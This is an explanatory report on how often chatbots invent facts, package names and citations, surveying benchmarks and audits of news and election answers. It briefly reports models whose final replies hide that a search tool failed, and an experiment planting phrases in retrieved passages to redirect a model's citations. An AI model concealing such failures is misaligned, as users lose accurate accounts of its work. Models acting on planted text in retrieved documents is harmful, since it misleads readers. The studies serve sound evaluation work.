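Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, tested 23 models on things that don't exist, whereas AA-Omniscience uses questions about things that do. They broke real terms and names into parts and recombined them, which produced "entermolecule chemistry", a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human" and an event called the "Delta Air train crash". They kept 62,411 combinations that appear nowhere in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A model passes if it abstains and fails if it answers as though the thing were real.

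The wording of the question made a large difference: Gemini 3.6 Flash failed 6% of the time when asked whether an invented term existed, but 42% of the time when asked what the term meant. The difference matters because people who have picked up a garbled name usually ask what it means without first asking whether it exists. A smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, answered a question about the Delta Air train crash by saying it was also known as the "North Tarrytown train disaster".

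Some of these failures do little harm. For example, "levamisole dermatitis" counts as non-existent, but a model can explain the phrase literally because levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin. Giving a date or place is harder to excuse. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave a date for 14% of the invented terms and a place for 27%.

Larger models weren't reliably better. Llama 3.3 70B gave meanings for 51% of a sample of invented terms, compared with 26% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The smaller model was one of the best at abstaining overall, but it also tended to abstain more on real things. When the researchers checked 64 abstentions by hand, 11 still contained a false statement about something else.

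Jung and Gonen argue that invented terms can stand in for rare real ones, which are harder to test in large numbers. Across models and question types, abstention rates on invented terms correlated at 0.78 with those on rare terms and at 0.31 with those on common terms. That makes the results relevant to specialised questions in medicine or law, though the study didn't include the strongest models of late 2026.

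Code written by a chatbot often relies on packages, which are ready-made pieces of software that programmers download from public registries. Some of the packages named in the code don't exist, and an attacker can register one of those names and publish malicious code under it.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) gave five models about 40,000 programming requests each in April 2026 and checked the packages they named against the live registries in November. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were invented. In an earlier study of 2024 models, commercial models averaged 5.2% and the best single result was 3.6%, so the leading commercial models had barely improved. The one open model Churilov tested, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8%, far below the 2024 average of 21.7% for open models.

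The ranking of models also depends on the denominator. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest error rate per package mention, 5.0%, but the lowest per request, about 2.2%. It declined or returned no usable code for nearly a third of the requests, and a reply without code can't contain a false package name.

All five models invented the same 104 package names at some point, and about half were one character away from the name of a real package. Churilov suggests that shared training text is one cause, since tutorials often call a package by an informal name. About six months later, 25 of the study's 2,282 invented names had been registered, and at least one of those packages contained malware.

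The first version of Churilov's paper, in May 2026, reported higher rates, from 4.6% to 6.1%. About a fifth of the packages it counted as invented were grading errors, many of them in correct code that called a real package by its module name. Such errors matter more as models improve. If 2% of AA-Omniscience's reference answers were wrong, they could explain very little of the 49% that GPT-5 got wrong in 2025, but up to a sixth of the 12% that Fable 5.2 got wrong.

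### What web search changes

AA-Omniscience tests models without web search, and neither PhantomBench nor Churilov's study compared the same models with and without it. None of the three therefore measures how web search affects the error rate, even though many people now use chatbots that search.

The available evidence on web search is informal. Jung and Gonen noticed that the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude often decline to answer questions about invented terms after searching the web, probably because the search finds nothing. They expect search to help less with rare terms, because it may return a few matches that the model misinterprets. In languages other than English, a search may find too little about real things and lead the model to decline needlessly.

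Search also depends on what the model already knows. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about MCP (Model Context Protocol). A model that doesn't recognise the abbreviation might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and get the wrong documents.

A search tool can also fail without the user noticing. OpenAI tested models without a working search tool on tasks that normally require one, and counted how often their final replies didn't mention the problem. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as Astra.

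Even a good search tool replaces some errors with others. Suppose it finds the right page for 90% of questions, the model misreports 5% of those pages, and the model answers falsely half the time when the search fails. The error rate is then 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50%, or 9.5%. That would be a large improvement for a model that gets 49% wrong from memory, but a small one for a model that gets 12% wrong. These numbers are invented for illustration, and finding the real ones would require testing the same questions with and without search.

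### From benchmark scores to everyday errors

The chance that an ordinary user will get a false answer depends on how often people ask each kind of question as well as how often the model gets it wrong. Benchmarks measure only how often the model is wrong, so these percentages don't show that chance. Artificial Analysis chooses hard questions and removes those that become easy, so a model's score can fall even if the model hasn't changed. OpenAI warns that error rates are likely to be much higher in its user-flagged conversations than in normal use.

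Other differences could make errors in everyday use more common than the scores suggest. AA-Omniscience uses only English questions, each answered with a single short fact, whereas a chatbot's reply usually contains many claims. If each claim independently had a 99% chance of being right, a reply with 20 claims would still contain at least one error about 18% of the time.

The model a person uses may also differ from the one in the table. Fable 5.2 scored 67 at its maximum setting. OpenAI reports the best result at any level of effort, and it runs the tests in a research environment or through its developer service, where replies can differ slightly from those in ChatGPT. Audits avoid this last problem by testing the consumer products themselves, but the auditors still choose the questions.

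## Audits of chatbot answers about news and elections

Audits published since October 2025 put the share of faulty chatbot answers about news and elections at 0% to 90%. The auditors tested different products with different questions, but much of the range comes from their different definitions of a faulty answer.

### The EBU and BBC study of news answers

In the EBU study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. In late May and early June 2025, each broadcaster asked all four chatbots the same 30 core questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The questions came from real searches by the public, and each began by asking the chatbot to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Some broadcasters also asked local questions, bringing the total to more than 3,000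 answers. The main results cover only the 2,709 answers to core questions.

Journalists at the broadcasters graded each answer on accuracy, sourcing and context. They also checked whether the answer separated opinion from fact and whether it added value judgements not in its source. They found a significant issue in 45% of answers and at least a minor one in 81%.

Sourcing was the most common problem. About 31% of answers had a significant sourcing problem, such as a link to a page that didn't support the claim, compared with 20% for accuracy and 14% for missing context. Gemini accounted for much of the sourcing figure, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Gemini had at least one significant issue of any kind in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity.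 Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 34% instead of 45%. The four differed little on accuracy, with significant problems in 18% to 22% of their answers.

Gemini often named a broadcaster as its source without linking to it. When Canada's CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires started, Gemini listed the key factors "according to CBC News", but none of its five links led to CBC. The journalists found incorrect or uncheckable sourcing claims of this kind in 54% of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4% of any other chatbot's. The EBU suspects that the opening request was partly responsible, because Gemini followed it in its wording but not in its links. Few ordinary users are likely to make such a request, so the 76% may overstate how often they encounter this fault.

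Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations. Perplexity's answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham included a "Key Quotes" section. One quotation, credited to the city council, appeared to be invented. Another changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions".

Other errors came from faulty reasoning about what a source did or didn't contain. Perplexity found nothing on the website of Georgia's public broadcaster about Elon Musk making a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not made one. Two NASA astronauts had just spent nine months on the International Space Station on a trip planned for eight days, but Gemini told Portugal's RTP that the idea of NASA astronauts being stuck in space was a misconception, perhaps from science fiction films.

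The chatbots declined to answer only 17 of the 3,113 core and local questions, or about 0.5%. This fits the argument of Kalai and colleagues that models learn to answer when they should abstain, but refusals would probably also be rare if most of the questions had answers that could be found.

### Whether the answers had improved

The BBC had run a similar test alone in December 2024, with the same four chatbots. The rates of significant issues below cover only the BBC's answers from the two rounds.

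| Type of issue | December 2024 (362 answers) | May–June 2025 (237 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Missing context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 12% | 3% |

With samples of this size, the 14-point fall in the first row is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 6-point fall in accuracy problems plausibly could be. Gemini improved most on accuracy, with the share of its answers that had problems falling from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity didn't improve. Gemini's sourcing stayed about as poor as before, with problems in 47% of answers.

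Two changes in the method complicate the comparison. The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions in the second, which may hide some improvement. The larger study also had to settle its questions further in advance, so it included fewer about developing stories, which are hard for chatbots. This may exaggerate the improvement.

The EBU said in 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it doesn't appear to have published a later round. Its figures therefore describe the products as they were about eighteen months ago.

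### Audits before the 2026 US elections

Election questions suit an audit because the law determines most of the answers and a wrong one can make someone lose their vote. In an early test in 2024, Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, a majority of the expert testers rated about half of the answers inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2, for example, wrote that Californians could vote by text message, which no US state allows.

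In May 2026, Forum AI, a start-up co-founded by Meta's former head of news partnerships, Campbell Brown, published an audit of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. The company asked the chatbots more than 3,100 questions about politics, health care, foreign affairs and other news topics. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. About 54% therefore failed without containing a factual error.

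A longer version of the story, The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, puts Grok's error rate at nearly 52% and reports that Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, built with advice from specialists in foreign affairs and geopolitics. Forum AI found that the answers that looked most professional and had the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain buried errors. Anthropic said it would welcome a chance to review the underlying data, and that it trains Claude to treat opposing viewpoints even-handedly. The other three companies didn't comment. Anthropic's request is reasonable, since a verdict of "biased" or "badly sourced" is hard to judge without seeing the answer.

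*AI and Elections* (2026), by the US non-profit States United, reported far fewer errors. States United tested free ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries with routine questions about registering, voting by mail, election dates and candidates. In autumn 2025 it found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's. In a second round of 402 answers, in January and February 2026, it found none.

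The first round asked three questions about six states, while the second asked a longer list about three states, so that zero can't be compared directly with the first round's result. During the second round, Google also began replacing its written summaries of election topics with bare lists of links, which can't give a false deadline. At least 79 of the 402 answers, about a fifth, were such lists.

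Even many error-free answers were of limited use. ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor, and mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4% of all its answers. Google's written summaries mentioned the official site 55.6% of the time, but its lists of links never recommended it. When States United asked Google's AI why the format had changed, it gave reasons that included making AI search more profitable. This is weak evidence about Google's motives, because chatbots can hallucinate explanations of their own design.

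The most detailed of the election audits came from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) covers 2,400 answers collected from six models in June 2026. For each of ten states, the researchers wrote 15 ordinary voting questions and five leading questions containing a false or misleading claim, then asked each question in English and Spanish.

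The headline figure of 29% flawed answers covers only the 900 English answers to ordinary questions. About 16% of these were incomplete, 6% outdated and 6% wrong. ISD counts the outdated and wrong answers and concludes that 12% could meaningfully mislead a voter. The share is probably higher under ISD's own grading rules, which define an incomplete answer as one that could lead to a failure such as a rejected ballot or a missed deadline.

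Recent changes in the law caused many of the errors. All six models wrongly stated, in at least one of the two languages, that a missing or incorrect date on the envelope could by itself invalidate a Pennsylvania postal ballot, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025. Five of the six stated that Arizona voters had five business days after the election to fix a problem with their signature, when the rule for 2026 was five calendar days. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the date of the election as 4 November, a day late.

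OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the ordinary questions in English, and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Muse Spark scored between 61% and 66%. Each model answered only 150 of these questions, once each, so the order of the last four could easily change if the test were repeated.

The share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish, mostly because the Spanish answers more often omitted a deadline, an exception or an accepted form of identification, even though they were as long as the English ones or longer. The share of outdated or wrong answers also rose, from 12% to 18%.

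The models handled the leading questions much better. They rejected the false or misleading claim in 91% of the English answers and 89% of the Spanish ones, and affirmed it in 1% and 2%. In Spanish, they were therefore more likely to give a poor answer to a plain question about postal voting than to a question based on a conspiracy theory. De la Fuente and colleagues attribute the better performance on leading questions to the many fact checks of well-known election rumours, and warn that it may not extend to new or local rumours.

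### Why the failure rates differ so much

The table sets out how each audit worked.

| Audit | Questions | Products | Graders | Share of answers that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | 30 news questions from real searches | Free versions of four chatbots | Journalists at the broadcasters | 45% on any criterion; 20% on accuracy |
| Forum AI | More than 3,100 on news topics, including elections | Four chatbots | Its own AI model | Elections only: 90% on accuracy, bias or sources; 36% with a factual error |
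| States United, second round | Routine voting questions in three states | Free ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries | Researchers, using official websites | 0% with a factual error; 88.9% of ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor incomplete |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | 15 ordinary voting questions for each of ten states | Six models, five of them through developer access | Analysts, helped by a language model | English: 29% flawed, 12% outdated or wrong. Spanish: 45% and 18% |

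Whether a chatbot's answer counts as a failure can depend on how an audit defines failure. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to vote by post in their state. It replies that any registered voter can request a ballot, that the request must arrive by 23 October, and that the voter must sign the return envelope. It links to a local newspaper article that confirms all three points. But the answer omits the state's requirement that first-time voters enclose a copy of their identification.

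This answer has no factual error, so it would pass States United's accuracy test and not count towards Forum AI's 36%. It would fail States United's other main test because it doesn't mention the official election website. ISD would probably grade it incomplete, since a first-time voter who followed it could have a ballot rejected, and it would count towards the 29% but not the 12%. A journalist on the EBU study might mark it down for missing context. If the newspaper article had omitted the October deadline, the answer would also have a sourcing problem, even though the date was right. Forum AI's grader could fail it just for relying on a poorly chosen source.

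Error rates also depend on how difficult the questions are. The EBU journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. ISD chose its ten states partly because their election rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so its figures are probably worse than a national average would be. The same fact can also be easier or harder depending on the question. Utah asks postal voters for four digits of an identification number, but in 2026 it still counts a ballot without them if the signature matches. The models mentioned the signature check in 10 of 12 answers when asked directly about this rule, but when they brought up the digits in answering broader questions, they mentioned it in only 4 of 9.

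Web search helps only if the model uses it. ISD turned search on for every model, but some answers cited no sources, probably because the model hadn't searched. Only a third of those answers were accurate and complete, and among those in Spanish, fewer than one in ten were. Search can also make chatbots more likely to answer when they shouldn't. The EBU study cites tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, in which the share of questions that chatbots didn't answer fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, as they adopted live search. False answers about the news became more common over the same period, which NewsGuard attributed partly to chatbots no longer declining to answer.

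Audit results can also depend on which version of a product is tested. ISD tested five of its six models through developer APIs, which may lack the election safeguards of the consumer apps. For example, Claude's app shows a banner that directs people with election questions to TurboVote, a non-partisan information service. A grader who sees only the generated answer would miss that banner.

Finally, results varied between broadcasters in the EBU study by more than chance would explain. Each broadcaster graded about 120 core answers. If the true rate of significant issues had been 45% everywhere, chance would have produced results from roughly 36% to 54%, but the actual range was 26% to 67%. Language and the amount of national coverage online may explain part of the excess, and differences in how strictly journalists graded may explain another part. The broadcasters also have a stake in the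 outcome, because chatbots use their reporting and may draw readers away from it.

An automatic grader applies the same rules to thousands of answers, but its grades need to be checked for mistakes. ISD used a language model to grade the answers to leading questions and estimated that the model was right at least 92% of the time. That estimate comes from a 5% sample, or about 30 of the 600 answers.

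### What changed after a fact check

An audit that repeats its questions can show whether published corrections reach chatbots. In its August 2026 analysis, Full Fact listed the mistakes that ChatGPT, Grok and several versions of Gemini made about false claims before and after it published articles on those claims. The list from before publication is more than three times as long as the one from after.

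Before the fact check, four models wrongly accepted an AI-generated picture of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II Moon mission. Afterward, only Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro were still listed as accepting it. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash had all accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power station, and only Grok still did after the fact check. Three models had accepted a fake photograph of a lunar crater with Earth in the background, and none of the three was still listed as accepting it.

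Gemini 3.1 Pro kept describing footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, although the footage was real but had a false caption. Before publication, Grok wrongly confirmed that Zohran Mamdani had said the UK had "lost its moral compass". Afterwards it made a new error, stating that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York.

These tests can't establish whether the fact checks caused the improvement. Other outlets may have debunked the same claims in the meantime, companies update their models, and a chatbot can give different answers to the same question on the same day. In a stronger test, researchers would delay publishing some fact checks, chosen at random, and ask about all the claims on the same dates.

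NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, who found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. Companies also fix particular answers when journalists point them out. After NPR showed Microsoft the questions that Bing's summaries had failed, Bing no longer produced summaries for them. Google said it had already updated some of its answers. These fixes help people who ask the same questions, but they make those questions unreliable for later audits, because a better score may reflect only the fixes.

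### Real users and ordinary search

Even an audit based on real searches doesn't reproduce how people use chatbots. Most auditors ask each question once, in a new conversation, and grade the first reply. Users add details about themselves, ask follow-up questions, and may have accounts that store information from earlier chats. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes an MIT project that examines the election answers different people receive. The project's researchers said it was too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy.

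Most audits also have no comparison group. A 29% rate of flawed answers is more worrying if voters would otherwise have read the official website than if they would have asked a neighbour. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a year earlier he would have advised voters to rely on an internet search, but that AI tools were becoming more accurate. He added that most voters are unlikely to spend hours researching their options in a county clerk's office.

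In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard ran an experiment that compared chatbots with search engines. The researchers took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread, and wrote two questions about each. One was a neutral question about whether the event had happened, and the other was worded as if it had, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and to four search engines, three of which also provided AI summaries for analysis.

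The chatbots clearly debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. To compare them with search, NPR counted only complete failures. A chatbot failed if it didn't challenge the story at all, and a search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story uncritically. By this measure, the chatbots failed less often than the ordinary search results, while the AI summaries failed more often. Google's summaries debunked the stories most of the time, but Bing's usually didn't.

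Both rules are lenient. A search engine passed if it offered one sound link, even if most people would have clicked on another. A chatbot's answer was not rated a complete failure if it included a single caveat, however late. For example, Meta AI wrongly credited the French magazine Le Point with a story about thousands of Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally, and mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

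Google objected to the method, arguing that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and that questions like those tested are rare. DuckDuckGo, whose summaries the test also covered, made a similar criticism. Propaganda stories are indeed a small part of what people look up, so the chatbots' favourable result may also not extend to topics such as postal voting or trade policy.

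None of these audits graded newspaper articles or broadcasts by the criteria used for chatbots. The EBU acknowledges that news organisations occasionally make the same kinds of error, but argues that, unlike chatbots, they have procedures to find and correct them. If journalists graded a mixed set of chatbot answers and short news reports without knowing which was which, the results would show how much of the 45% is specific to chatbots.

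## Tests of whether cited sources exist and support the claim

Sourcing problems, the most common problem in the EBU study, take very different amounts of work to detect. A reader can notice a dead link in seconds, but has to read the whole cited article to discover that it doesn't contain the claim.

### Types of misattribution

The simplest type is an invented source. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* reports that when Canada's CBC asked whether Türkiye is in the European Union, ChatGPT linked to a nonexistent Wikipedia article on the "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040". The EU has no official policy of that name.

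In other cases the source exists but doesn't contain what the chatbot attributes to it. Perplexity wrote that Tagesschau, the news site of Germany's ARD, described Viktor Orbán's rule in Hungary as authoritarian and illiberal. The Tagesschau page it cited contained no such description.

A chatbot can also credit real words to the wrong person. ChatGPT attributed the description of Ukraine's minerals deal as "balanced and fair" to Volodymyr Zelensky, but the article it cited correctly named the speaker as his economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko. Chatbots make similar errors about news outlets. Gemini listed Sweden's broadcaster SVT among the critics who say Orbán has undermined democratic institutions, although SVT had expressed no such opinion.

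A subtler error occurs with syndicated articles, when an AI system credits the outlet that republished the work instead of the original source. Perplexity wrote "According to RTBF" about the Myanmar earthquake, but the Belgian broadcaster had taken the cited articles almost entirely from news agencies and labelled them as shared work.

Finally, a chatbot can use text without crediting the source. NPR's evaluator complained that a Perplexity answer mixed direct quotations and paraphrase without quotation marks, which "can be considered plagiarism".

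Models use facts without credit much more often, though this isn't plagiarism in the same sense. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, asked models from four companies about 2,267 Canadian news stories with web search turned off. For events before the models' training ended, 74% of responses showed at least some knowledge of the story, and 92% of those named no source. Some of these facts may have come from news agencies or Wikipedia, so the result doesn't prove that the models got them from a particular newspaper. With search turned on, 52% of responses linked to a Canadian news site, but only 28% named a Canadian outlet in the text. When the researchers asked for sources directly, the share that did rose to between 74% (Grok) and 97% (Claude), so the models can name outlets but usually don't unless asked.

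### Citation precision and citation recall

Researchers often grade citations with two measures, which *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) applied to early AI search products. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of sentences supported by their citations.

Suppose a chatbot answers a question about a closed bridge in five sentences.

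| Sentence | Citations | Citations that support it | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge closed on 3 March. | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Inspectors had found cracks in two cables. | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Repairs will cost £4 million. | 1 | 0 | No |
| Buses now use the northern crossing. | 0 | 0 | No |
| The council expects to reopen the bridge in autumn. | 2 | 1 | Yes |

Four of the six citations support their sentences, so precision is 67%. Three of the five sentences have support, so recall is 60%. The sentence about buses counts against recall even if it is true, because the reader cannot check it from the answer.

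Citation precision and recall are each easy to improve at the expense of the other. A five-sentence answer with one good citation, supporting one sentence, would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%. Neither measures truth, since a sentence can accurately repeat an article that is wrong. Recall also depends on the question. In the 2023 study, it averaged only 44% on open-ended essay questions, which few web pages answer directly.

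### The Tow Center's test of AI search tools

Judging whether a source supports a claim is partly subjective, but Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism avoided most of that subjectivity by asking questions with one right source. For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, they took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from each article, making 1,600 queries. Each tool had to identify the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The articles were easy to find with ordinary search, because the researchers used only excerpts for which Google returned the original in its first three results.

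The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity got 37% wrong and Grok 3 got 94% wrong. DeepSeek credited the wrong source 115 times out of 200, and Gemini gave only one completely correct response. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, but only 15 of its 200 responses included any sign of doubt, and it never declined to answer.

Copilot was the only tool that declined more queries than it answered. According to TechSpot, it declined 104 of 200 queries and answered 66 of the other 96 completely wrong, which is 33% of all its queries but 69% of those it answered. The paid tools, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, declined fewer queries than their free versions, so they got more right and also more wrong.

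Chatbots sometimes identified the right article but gave a broken link. Grok 3 cited addresses that led to error pages in 154 of its 200 responses. Commercial agreements with publishers didn't guarantee a link to the original article. Perplexity Pro cited republished copies for three of ten articles from the Texas Tribune, a Perplexity partner. ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the San Francisco Chronicle, whose owner has a deal with OpenAI, and gave no link for it.

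People rarely paste in an excerpt and ask where it came from, and the researchers ran each query only once. Some publishers also blocked the tools' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. That may be an acceptable reason for a tool not to find an article, but naming a different article is still an error.

Nobody appears to have repeated the Tow Center's test on newer systems. The nearest equivalent is *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, which put questions drawn from same-day BBC articles to six chatbots in February 2026. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its responses, more than any other model. GPT-5 cited it in 0.2% but answered 85% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited it but answered 90% correctly. We can't tell from these figures whether the Tow Center's 60% has fallen, because any source with the right fact was acceptable.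 The BBC also restricts AI crawlers, so a chatbot that never cites it may be complying with those restrictions.

### Invented academic references

Academic references suit this kind of test because a paper either exists or doesn't. For *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (2025), Linardon, Jarman and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write six short literature reviews on mental health in June 2025. Of its 176 references, 35 (20%) were invented, 64 were real papers with at least one wrong detail, and 77 were fully correct. The headline of Mallett's *Study* (2025), a news story on Tech.co, said more than half were fabricated, which is true only if real papers with a wrong detail, such as a page number, count as fabricated.

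GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on depression, but 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, which have much smaller literatures. This fits the theory that models make more errors about facts that appear rarely in their training text. But GPT-4o wrote only two reviews per disorder, and references in the same review aren't independent, so the gap is less certain than the number of references suggests.

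Newer models still invent references when they can't search. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it. Overall, 55% of the responses were invented references, but that average includes many small and old models. For the five models released in 2026, 35% were invented and 32% were correct in every detail checked.

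Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented references, 10%, partly because it declined to answer 52% of the time. When it answered, it invented 21% of its references. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and invented 13%. The study accepted any real paper, even one that didn't support the passage, so these figures measure only whether the references exist.

Both studies explicitly prompted models for references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) criticises earlier research for never testing how often models give references without being asked. The risk to an ordinary user also depends on this frequency.

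People repeat some of these invented sources in court filings and scientific papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint collections and PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. Some references have always failed to match any database because of formatting errors or obscure sources. The researchers therefore used the failure rate from before chatbots became common as a baseline and attributed the later excess to models.

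By August 2025 the excess was between 0.2% and 0.4% of references in three of the collections, and 1.9% in SSRN, which holds preprints mainly in social science and law. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. Most appeared a few to a paper, in otherwise normal reference lists. The excess was also larger in fields whose papers showed more signs of AI-assisted writing. This supports the view that models produced the invented references, but doesn't prove it for any single one.

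Smaller counts rely on checking by hand. Denny, Hua and Barbre (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, confirmed 17 invented references in the 2026 proceedings of a leading computing education conference, up from three in 2025. The 17 appeared in 2.3% of the 2026 papers. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) cites a higher figure for ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, where 60 of 300 sampled submissions contained at least one AI hallucination. Those submissions had not yet passed review, and the field uses AI heavily.

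### Whether real links support the answer

Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that 30% to 50% of individual statements in medical answers may lack adequate support from their sources, according to *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. In *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, Webb (2026) describes a newer test that covers general factual questions. Oumi, which sells tools for building AI models, ran the test at the request of The New York Times. It used questions from SimpleQA and checked every claim in 1,609 of Google's AI summaries against the passages that Google's links pointed to.

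About 91% of the summaries answered the question correctly, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. Of the individual claims, 67% were supported. Many of the unsupported claims were extra details in summaries that got the main answer right.

Oumi also compared two versions of Google's model on the same 158 questions. With the newer version, the share of summaries that were correct rose from 89% to 94%, but the share that were both correct and fully supported by their links fell from 52% to 38%.

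An unsupported claim may still be true. Oumi looked only at the highlighted passages, so a claim counted as unsupported even if the evidence was elsewhere on the page. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. Errors in SimpleQA's reference answers would affect the 91% figure but not the 67% figure, which comes from comparing claims with web pages.

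### How false citations arise

When a model writes a reference from memory, some parts are easier to predict than others. When the models tested by Topaz and colleagues cited a real paper with a working identifier, they got the journal right 97% of the time and the year 96%, but the list of authors only 52%. They usually got the first author right and made up the rest, probably because other papers tend to mention a study by its first author alone. Identifiers are even harder because the digits can't be predicted from the title. One model gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue and the heart but the identifier of an orthodontics paper.

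Chatbots that can search the web don't always do so. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) describes an example from January 2026, when US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The magazine Wired asked ChatGPT about the capture hours later, and the response was that he had not been captured. When the Tow Center asked the same question two days after the raid, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. Automatic systems determine which questions trigger a search, and the companies don't disclose how.

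False citations can also arise when a system writes the text first and attaches links afterwards, which *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls post-rationalization. Command R+, the model examined in that paper, writes an answer without citations and then a version with them. A citation added this way may be correct, because the page supports the sentence, but unfaithful, because the model didn't use the page to write it. If the model's memory is wrong, the system may still attach whichever page looks closest.

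Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, showed that adding a few words to a passage can change which source a model cites. They had a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, answer questions from five passages and cite one for each sentence. They then copied four words from one of its sentences into a passage it hadn't cited for that sentence, and ran the question again. In one case the model had correctly written that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, citing an article about Ledger. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead.

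Citations moved in this way for 9% to 15% of sentences in three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 3% in a set based on other web pages. Three versions of the model with extra training in searching and answering correctly did no better overall. The experiment shows that this model chooses some citations by matching words. Larger commercial models may do so less often, and real web pages rarely contain planted phrases.

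### How well automatic checking works

Software can check whether references exist, but many of the references it fails to find are real. The system that Zhao and colleagues built matched 95.1% of references to a database on the first attempt. A language model then removed non-academic sources and repaired badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched before a final search of Google Scholar. Invented references made up less than 0.4% of the total in three of the four collections, so a journal that rejected every reference still unmatched before the final search would mostly reject real ones.

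A program that tests only whether a reference's DOI, the permanent code that leads to a paper's web page, works can miss invented references. Linardon and colleagues found 33 invented references with DOIs, and 21 would pass this test because their DOIs led to real but unrelated papers. Matching the title would catch those 21, but not a reference that combines a real title with invented co-authors. A reliable checker therefore has to compare every field with the database record.

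The databases are also becoming less reliable. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, and Zhao and colleagues found that a growing number of these entries match no real publication. Their system accepts a title that several papers have cited, so it would miss an invented reference that authors had copied from one another. Models seem to make up new references rather than repeat invented ones already in print. Topaz and colleagues tested models on 50 published passages that had contained an invented reference, and the models' identifiers matched the original invented ones only 0.1% of the time.

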